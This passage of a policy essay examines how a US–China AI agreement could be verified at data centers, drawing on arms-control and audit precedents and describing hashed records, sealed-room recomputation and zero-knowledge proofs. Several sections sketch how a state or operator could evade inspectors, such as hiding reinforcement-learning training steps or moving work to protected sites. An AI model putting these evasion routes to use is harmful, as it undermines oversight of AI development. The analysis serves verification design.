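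States came to accept routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but none requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have not used challenge rights against violators with a powerful ally, and suggest that anomalies in computing data should automatically trigger an AI inspection. Declaring a stockpile also does not guarantee compliance. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again.

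Managed access looks less useful for data centers than its popularity among researchers suggests. It lets a host log off its computers, which would remove most of what inspectors need to see. It is also slow, since a host may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into a challenged site. The inference center could complete six illegal post-training runs in that time. Traces of a chemical can survive for weeks on pipes and walls, but an operator can erase a chip's memory within minutes. Challenge inspections would therefore need records that the operator had committed to earlier.

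### Audit papers in Hong Kong

The most relevant precedent for access to records between the United States and China comes from accounting. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China blocked full inspections of firms on its territory, arguing that audit papers might contain state secrets. These papers hold the evidence behind a company's accounts, such as contracts, bank confirmations and notes from interviews.

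In December 2020 Congress changed the incentives by passing a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if American inspectors couldn't examine its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk. In August 2022 Chinese regulators signed an agreement with the PCAOB.

According to the PCAOB, its inspectors could choose any firm and any audit without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete, unredacted audit papers, keep the information they needed and interview staff. They could view some material, such as personal data, but not take it away. China's securities regulator described the same agreement more cautiously, emphasizing that the papers would pass through Chinese regulators and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. The agreement could evidently work even though the two sides described it differently in public, provided that the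 inspectors got what they needed in practice.

The PCAOB's inspectors apparently had enough access to reach unwelcome conclusions. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong in autumn 2022, and in December the board announced that it had received full access. Its first reports, in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined. By the end of that year, it had also fined three Chinese firms a total of $7.9 million.

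But China had some control over which companies' audits would be open to inspection. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which would eventually put their audits out of the inspectors' reach. A government under an AI agreement could similarly move its most sensitive work to classified sites before inspections began.

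### What 99 inspection arrangements can and can't show

Researchers at Uppsala University have compiled a database of 99 verification mechanisms, meaning separate inspection arrangements within treaties, from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) analyzes who carries out each one. In treaties between two states, the parties almost always inspect each other. In treaties among more states, the parties inspect each other under 53% of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspects under 26%, and an existing outside body inspects under 21%.

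International bodies also more often receive broad access to areas of a site, while states inspecting each other concentrate on deep access to particular items. International bodies carry out nine of the 13 challenge inspections the treaties provide for. Using the same database, Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that these bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states do.

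If an agreement between the United States and China alone followed the usual pattern, American and Chinese inspectors would examine a few things closely, such as selected segments of a job. An international inspectorate might be better at watching whole sites. Coe and Vaynman add that a third party could in principle remove the conflict between assurance and secrecy by reporting only whether a state complied. But both sides would have to trust the third party, and they might not, because the CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

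The counts are a weak guide to how much access a government would accept. The database contains only provisions that negotiators agreed on, so it leaves out the many talks that failed over access. It also counts unused rights the same as rights that inspectors use every week. Several mechanisms may belong to one treaty, so the 99 mechanisms are not 99 independent decisions. The data end in 2015, before the audit agreement.

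The two teams draw different lessons from the same data. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with government oversight of laboratories under bilateral agreements, while preparing for an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international organization that relies mainly on continuous monitoring.

### From plutonium accounts to workload records

| Precedent | Nearest equivalent at a data center | Main difference |
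|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accounts | Chip-hours available and used | Material can be weighed again later; past computation can't |
| Missile telemetry | Power and network measurements | Rivals could intercept missile broadcasts from outside the country |
| Chemical inspections | Partly covered server halls | The evidence of a violation is on the computers |
| Audit papers | Job lists and billing records | Companies had chosen to raise money in the inspecting country |

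Nuclear accounts, which states have accepted disclosing for half a century, are the best precedent for a job list. They record how much material a plant has, but knowing that a store holds 40 kilograms of plutonium doesn't help anyone make it. A list of chips and running times reveals more, as the example of one month's records showed, but it doesn't contain the model.

Recomputation goes beyond this precedent because inspectors would need the model itself. IAEA inspectors take samples of nuclear material, but a few grams of plutonium are of little use to a thief, while a complete copy of a model is as useful as the original. The nuclear precedent therefore supports inspecting job lists much more strongly than it supports handing over the files needed to rerun those jobs.

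In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe study how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control agreements. Daley draws on their work to contrast missile silos, which are easy to recognize and separate from civilian life, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI chips fall between the two. They sit in large, visible buildings, but the same cluster may serve customers, researchers and the armed forces. Inspecting workload records therefore looks much harder than counting chips, which resembles an ordinary arms control problem.

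The audit case is more encouraging about access to records, because China let Americans read sensitive files about Chinese companies after years of refusing. It agreed because the United States could credibly threaten those companies' access to its stock market. Chips might provide similar leverage if the United States sold them only to facilities that accepted inspection. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced NVIDIA chip it can buy under license, because it is trying to build its own supply. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the United States tightened restrictions that month on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. China has less reason to let inspectors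 into its data centers in return for chips it doesn't want or can't get.

None of these precedents comes close to whole-lab inspection, which would give inspectors continuous access to code and internal messages. The most intrusive inspections Coe and Vaynman describe took place in countries that had just lost wars: Germany after the First World War and Iraq after the Gulf War. The United States and China would be negotiating as equals, and each could refuse.

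Shared testing might make a modest agreement easier to reach. Daley points to a group of scientific experts who spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The experts could work while governments still disagreed about the treaty. AI researchers would have to move much faster, but they could test what each method detects and what information it leaks before either government committed to using it.

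### What Washington and Beijing have offered

The United States and China now talk about AI, but about warnings rather than inspections. On September 20, 2026, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, quotes him on the value of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the proposal left out export controls on chips.

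Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two countries agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' public descriptions, which match closely and differ mainly in the White House's use of President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, as the summit closed, that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The statements published afterward don't commit either country to limiting its AI development.

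Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports. A week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

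Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. That commitment concerns how armed forces use AI, so inspecting a data center's training records would do little to verify it.

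The United States and China are further apart on limits to AI development itself. Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That position concerns who should make the rules and leaves open whether China would let foreign inspectors check compliance.

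Chip registers, training limits and access to workload records remain proposals from researchers. These proposals include the MIRI draft, whole-lab inspection and three approaches to verification that American and Chinese authors have described together. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly offered to let the other inspect its AI data centers, even to count the chips.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the comparison with arms control is a mistake, because AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons, and countries compete over inputs such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. It says that methods for counting and capping weapons were not designed for this kind of competition. This is a strong objection to any agreement that requires verifying what AI can do, but it is less convincing against a limit on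 training, because computing power is one of the inputs the institute lists, and inspectors can count the chips that supply it.

Daley argues that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A government that expects a short lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has little reason to accept monitoring, however well inspectors protect its secrets. If both governments expect any lead to be temporary, each may at least want warning of what the other is building. The incident channel is a small step in that direction. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

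## Checking records without reading them in full

Neither government is likely to give the other copies of its companies' workload records, but inspectors may not need them. They need to know whether a record passes certain tests, such as whether a job ran an approved model, and they can learn this without keeping or even seeing the record. An article in Lawfare applies this idea to an agreement between the United States and China. One side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result and evidence that the first side used the right program and data.

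### Redacted records, read on site

In the simplest version, which needs little technology, the operator shows inspectors the scheduler's list of jobs on a screen at the data center, with the sensitive fields blacked out, and the inspectors take no copy away. The IAEA already examines some sensitive designs on the host's premises. For job 48213, the disputed job in the second hall of the inference center, inspectors would need the start and end times, the servers and the number of chips, but not the name or the account.

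Inspectors have to be sure that the operator only hid fields and didn't change any. The operator can prove this by hashing each field separately:

1. It adds a long random number to each of the nine fields and hashes each pair.
2. It hashes the nine results together and sends inspectors that single hash when the job ends.
3. At the inspection, it shows the agreed fields with their random numbers, but only the hashes of the hidden fields.
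4. Inspectors recalculate the combined hash. If it matches the one they already have, the visible fields are the originals.

The random numbers are necessary because some fields have few possible values. A job at this center can use between 1 and 4,096 chips, so an inspector with a plain hash of that field could try every possibility in a fraction of a second.

Inspectors can still see and remember whatever is left unredacted, and the sizes and times of jobs alone reveal a lot about a company's plans. The operator could round the figures, but that makes compute accounting less exact. For example, rounding job 48213 to the nearest hour could change its total by up to 1,024 chip-hours.

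The host also has to trust the inspectors. A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI notes that audits by people need "some access and trust", and lists audit trails that are hard to falsify as an alternative. But states could start using redacted records almost at once, because hashing is a common technique. Their main drawback is that even an authentic entry contains only what the operator chose to write. Someone has to examine the prompts, the answers and the model to find out whether "chat-serving-b" was really a chat service.

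### Job 48213 in a trusted cluster

A trusted cluster can do this without showing any of them to the inspectors. Suppose power sensors raised alarms in the second hall during the job, and the network settings turned out to join all 256 servers into one group. The operator insists that the job was inference. In a version of Cankaya's design that uses segments of one chip-hour, the two sides could settle the dispute as follows:

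1. **Commitment.** While the job ran, the operator stored the prompts, answers, model version and settings for each chip-hour, and sent inspectors a hash of each file within the hour. The inspectors now have about 70,700 hashes and none of the content.
2. **Selection.** Each side picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. They then reveal the numbers and add them together, and the sum determines which 90 files to check. Neither side can steer the choice.
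3. **Delivery.** The operator brings the 90 files and the model into a sealed room at the data center. Small computers supplied by each side check the files against the hashes.
4. **Model check.** The same computers hash the model and look for the result in the register of approved models.
5. **Rerun.** An eight-chip server answers the prompts again, without access to the original answers. This takes about 11 hours.
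6. **Verdict.** Each side's computer compares the new answers with the originals. If both reach the same result, the room releases a short form with the number of files checked, the number that matched and whether the model was an approved one.

Ninety files are enough because the inspectors already suspect a particular job. That job could exceed the post-training limit on its own only if it were almost entirely training, which inspectors would detect from two or three files. Ninety files also give them a 99% chance of detecting training that makes up only 5% of the job, about 3,500 chip-hours or a twentieth of the limit, provided that false files fail the check. Inspectors would need 1,497 samples to search the center's whole year for a run of 10²³ FLOP.

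The form reveals less than one byte of information because it has only 182 possible versions, while the model in the room may take up 140 GB. This limit holds only if the two sides fix the questions in advance. An inspector who could keep asking new yes-or-no questions could extract a customer's prompt or a model's design one answer at a time.

Inspectors may also need to keep their tests secret, because a test for banned uses works less well if the operator can study it and adjust its records. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described audits in which developers keep their models private and auditors keep their tests private. That is harder to arrange between rival states, because the operator would have to let a program it can't read examine its most valuable files. Strictly limiting the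 length of the program's verdict would reduce the risk of it leaking those files.

### Who has to trust whom

Cankaya assumes that no chip exists that both governments trust, so each side relies only on small, simple computers of its own. Neither side has to trust the powerful server that reruns the work, because both check its output. Confidential data is not allowed to leave the data center, even encrypted, so the inspectors' computers would presumably have to stay too once they had held any of it.

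Much then depends on physical security. Guards, cameras and sensors have to ensure that nobody changes the wiring or sneaks in a transmitter. The host can also insist that inspection teams include people from diverse backgrounds, who watch one another.

A state could secretly practice an attack on a copy of the inspectors' equipment. Cankaya replies that a cheater who wants to stay hidden has to succeed every time, because inspectors need to catch it only once. The attacker would also have to make the equipment produce convincing false results, since inspectors would notice missing hashes if it were simply disabled.

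*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes running such private checks in a data center that both sides have verified, and adding special-purpose verification hardware to ordinary data centers. One shared center would be easier to guard than a sealed room at every site, but models and prompts would have to be sent to it, which Cankaya's design rules out.

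The two proposals also differ on timing. Cankaya wants equipment that states could install within weeks or months, at under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally under 1%. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data center computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. Parts of the system now exist. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. It also describes a test site at the startup Lucid Computing, which uses racks of H100 servers to test verification methods against attack. These pilots will help show which timetable is realistic.

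### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does the work of the sealed room with mathematics. The operator's computer produces a file that shows that an agreed calculation on committed data gave a stated result, and reveals nothing else about the data. Many such systems work roughly like this:

1. The operator commits to its private data, such as a model's parameters.
2. Its computer writes out the steps of the calculation as a long list of numbers, which have to satisfy fixed equations if every step is correct.
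3. It turns the list into polynomials, which are sums of powers such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1, and commits to them.
4. A hash of those commitments selects random points, so the operator can't know the points in advance.
5. The operator reveals the polynomials' values at those points, and the verifier checks that the equations hold there.

Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the system has *N* possible points, then

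chance that a random point fails to expose a false equation ≤ *d* ÷ *N*

With a degree of one billion and 2¹²⁸ possible points, the chance is about 3 in 10³⁰. The operator mixes extra random numbers into the polynomials so that the revealed values give no information about the private data.

Both sides have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proofs, but neither has to trust the other's chips, guards or building. They also need to know which model a commitment belongs to. A proof can show that the same hidden model gave every answer, but someone has to examine that model once and register its commitment as approved.

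The problem is that producing a proof has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than the inference itself, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

### FlashProve

That gap narrowed considerably in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype the company built with researchers from the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. FlashProve proves that one committed set of model weights produced a particular reply, without revealing the weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", rules that slow AI development.

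The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. The table gives the main results from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hardware for making proofs | One H100, 24 processor cores, about 290 GB of memory |
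| Speed | About 110 tokens per second |
| GPU cost compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once per 16 million requests or so |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that proving an answer takes roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of plain inference. The inference center would need about 295,000 to 385,000 extra H100s to prove every answer, which is infeasible.

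Inspectors could instead ask for proofs of randomly chosen requests. FlashProve suits this because it makes proofs after the model has answered. Suppose the operator commits to every request separately, and all requests take about the same amount of computing. To have a 95% chance of detecting a run of 10²⁴ FLOP hidden under false entries over a year, inspectors would need proofs for 149 requests. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 could produce these in about 23 minutes. For a run of 10²³ FLOP, they would need 1,497 proofs, which would take about four hours. The time needed to prove each answer is therefore a minor problem for inspections that rely on sampling.

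The limits on what FlashProve can prove matter more. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and many real conversations are longer. It is also designed for a user who has already seen the prompt and reply and wants to know which model replied. An inspector would have to see the text too, unless a future version kept it secret as well as the model's weights.

There may also be errors in the software. The team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound and keeps secret data hidden, and to write one of its two checking programs. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Nobody has formally checked the program that makes the proofs. A fault there is mainly a risk to the operator, because that program has to keep the weights hidden. Constantin (2026),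 in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, calls the release "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

FlashProve also covers only inference. Researchers at the May workshop discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of computing used in training, but the workshop summary treats evidence about training as future research. Inspectors at a site with a permit to train would still need recomputation.

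### Work that nobody declared

Razzaq writes that FlashProve could help regulators confirm that hardware serves inference. Proofs of declared answers can't confirm this alone, because an operator can prove all its inference and also train a model.

Suppose the inference center ran Maverick and proved 10 million answers of 1,024 tokens each in one day. FlashProve's speed and its 72-fold overhead imply that an H100 normally serves about 8,000 tokens per second, so generating the answers would have taken around 360 of the center's 98,304 daily chip-hours. All 10 million proofs could be valid even if more than 99% of the center's capacity was used for something else.

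Like recomputation, a proof also doesn't show which chips produced the answer.

Private checks can therefore provide strong evidence that declared work follows the rules. Ruling out undeclared work, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate task, requires chip counts, compute accounting, sensors or network taps. According to the workshop summary, Baker has also proposed detecting undeclared work with memory checks, including cryptographic proofs that a data center has erased its chips' memory.

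### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

American and Chinese researchers have also begun to discuss combining methods together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider how to turn policy goals into concrete, checkable claims. They describe three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The methods for inspecting a data center fit these headings roughly as follows.

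| Approach | Methods that fit it | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Inspectors, interviews, redacted records read on site | The people who look, and the host's willingness to admit them |
| Proof-based | Commitments, recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs | Sound mathematics and software, and complete declarations |
| Infrastructure-based | Chip features, network taps, power sensors | Devices that nobody has altered |

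Some methods belong under more than one heading. The sealed room, for example, needs guards as well as checks of mathematical commitments. Each approach can make up for a weakness in another. Inspectors on site can check that nobody has bypassed a network tap, the tap can reveal traffic missing from the declarations, and proofs can let inspectors check declared work they aren't allowed to read.

Shih and colleagues stress that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and companies. They also discuss how to conduct the research so that both countries trust it. This may be as important as the methods themselves, since a Chinese official has little reason to accept a sealed room if only Americans have tested its security.

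### Allowing only inference

States could also reduce disclosure by choosing a rule that is easier to check. An inference-only rule would let monitored chips run approved models and do nothing else. Inspectors at the inference center would need to confirm only that the models were on the approved list and that no other work ran. They would not have to judge training code, review datasets or add up the FLOP of many small training jobs.

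Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, reports growing interest in this approach among verification researchers. *AI 2040*, a scenario the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026, proposes verifying inference first and training later.

That order is practical because an approved model doesn't change, so inspectors can register it once and rerun any answer from a prompt and a few settings. Companies also have their own reason to develop the technology, since proof of which model is running protects them against insiders and tampering.

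An inference-only rule could also make an agreement less disruptive. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, an overview by a writer who disclaims expertise, David (in Somerville) (2026) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that tools for checking workloads would let them restart. Under the MIRI draft, for example, the inference center would have to power off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

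Lui objects to devoting most of the field's technical work and political effort to verifying inference, but doesn't dispute that such verification is useful. Lui describes training verification as arguably more demanding, but notes that it would let some training continue. If governments could verify only inference, they would have to either stop all training at monitored sites or let it go unchecked. The MIRI draft allows small training runs and makes exceptions for purposes such as medicine, and an inference-only rule would allow neither. Small runs could move to unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, but at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization the largest of these would take about 18 days to do 10²² FLOP, while the whole inference center would take less than two hours. A ban that restricts honest users this much may be harder for governments to keep.

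Reinforcement learning also makes inference and training harder to tell apart, because most of its computing can go into generating answers. An operator could have the approved model generate the answers openly, as if for customers, and hide only the learning step. If that step took 20% of the computing, a run of 10²³ FLOP would require 14,000 hidden chip-hours, or 0.04% of the center's year. Once training changes the model, its later answers would fail recomputation, so this method works best if the operator collects a large set of answers first and then trains on them.

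The operator would still have to send the answers to the training chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes recomputing outputs exactly enough to keep hidden channels below 0.01% of capacity, which would stop developers from smuggling such answers out through the network taps. The essay's guess is that developers would need at least a year to work around this condition or either of its other two, unless AI greatly sped up their research. That might be enough time to get training verification ready.

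An inference-only rule also leaves many powerful chips running. In *Plan A*, a follow-up to *AI 2040*, Larsen (2026) reports Tom Davidson's objection to the scenario's plan to keep many chips away from research on more capable AI. Davidson calls such computing power "dry tinder" because states could quickly redirect the chips if the agreement broke down. The same is true of chips reserved for inference, and the center's chips could pass the post-training limit within a day. Larsen suggests a variant that mainly restricts the amount of computing power, which would also be easier to enforce. Inspectors would need to read less, too, because a state with fewer chips can do less in the hours its records don't account for.

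### Lighter inspection at sensitive sites

An agreement can give inspectors different access at different sites. The MIRI draft permits less intrusive methods at sensitive facilities, which makes sense for a military data center, where even a list of running times could be valuable to an enemy. But lighter inspection benefits the state being inspected, so states would argue over how to allocate it fairly.

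Suppose one state has 10 million H100-equivalents and another has 2 million. If each may keep 1% of its chips under lighter inspection, the first can exempt 100,000 from full inspection and the second only 20,000, which the second would call unfair. If both may exempt the same number, the first could object that it has more military computing to protect. Under the MIRI limits, even 20,000 chips is far too many, since they could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours.

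Other members of the coalition might also object. The United States and China, which would lead it, both have large armed forces and intelligence agencies that could claim special treatment. A smaller country whose only big data center serves commercial customers would have to open its records while the leading powers kept some of theirs closed. Companies would also have a reason to move their most sensitive projects to protected sites.

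States could make this fairer by requiring stricter hardware limits wherever inspectors see fewer records. At a protected site, for example, chips might have to stay in isolated groups of eight, each needing a year to reach 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors could check the isolation by looking at the cables, without reading any job records. The armed forces could still run smaller models there, but not the largest ones at a useful speed. A government that refused these limits would at least show that it wanted the protected chips for larger workloads than the limits allow.

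### More access after an anomaly

Access could also start low everywhere and increase when something looks wrong. For job 48213, the steps might be as follows.

| What has happened | What inspectors get next |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Chip counts, sensor readings and hashes |
| Sensors raise a sustained alarm | The redacted scheduler entry |
| The entry doesn't explain the alarm | A check of 90 files in the sealed room |
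| One or more files fail | A check of 300 more files from the same job |
| Four or more of the 300 fail | Interviews, and the relevant code and logs read on site |
| The operator refuses any step | The chips stay off until it complies |

Most honest operators would rarely get beyond the second or third step, so most records would stay closed. The extra 300 files help separate faults from cheating. If software faults spoiled 0.1% of honest files, an honest operator would have about a 9% chance of at least one failure among the first 90, but only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of four or more among the next 300. If 5% of the files were false, about 15 of the 300 would fail, and the chance of fewer than four failures would be about 1 in 6,000. An eight-chip server could do the second check in a day and a half.

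These odds assume that faults occur independently, but one bad software update could spoil hundreds of files at once. The last steps would have to distinguish that from a violation. Cankaya argues that any such procedure must end with a definite finding of either technical error or malice.

Expanding inspectors' access in steps also gives both sides new ways to misbehave. An inspecting state that wanted to read a company's code might set its sensors to raise alarms easily, and the operator might delay each step until the evidence was gone. The agreement would need fixed alarm thresholds, tested jointly in advance, and deadlines measured in hours. Alarms would also need to trigger closer inspection automatically, because a government that must first accuse a rival may decide not to ask for it.
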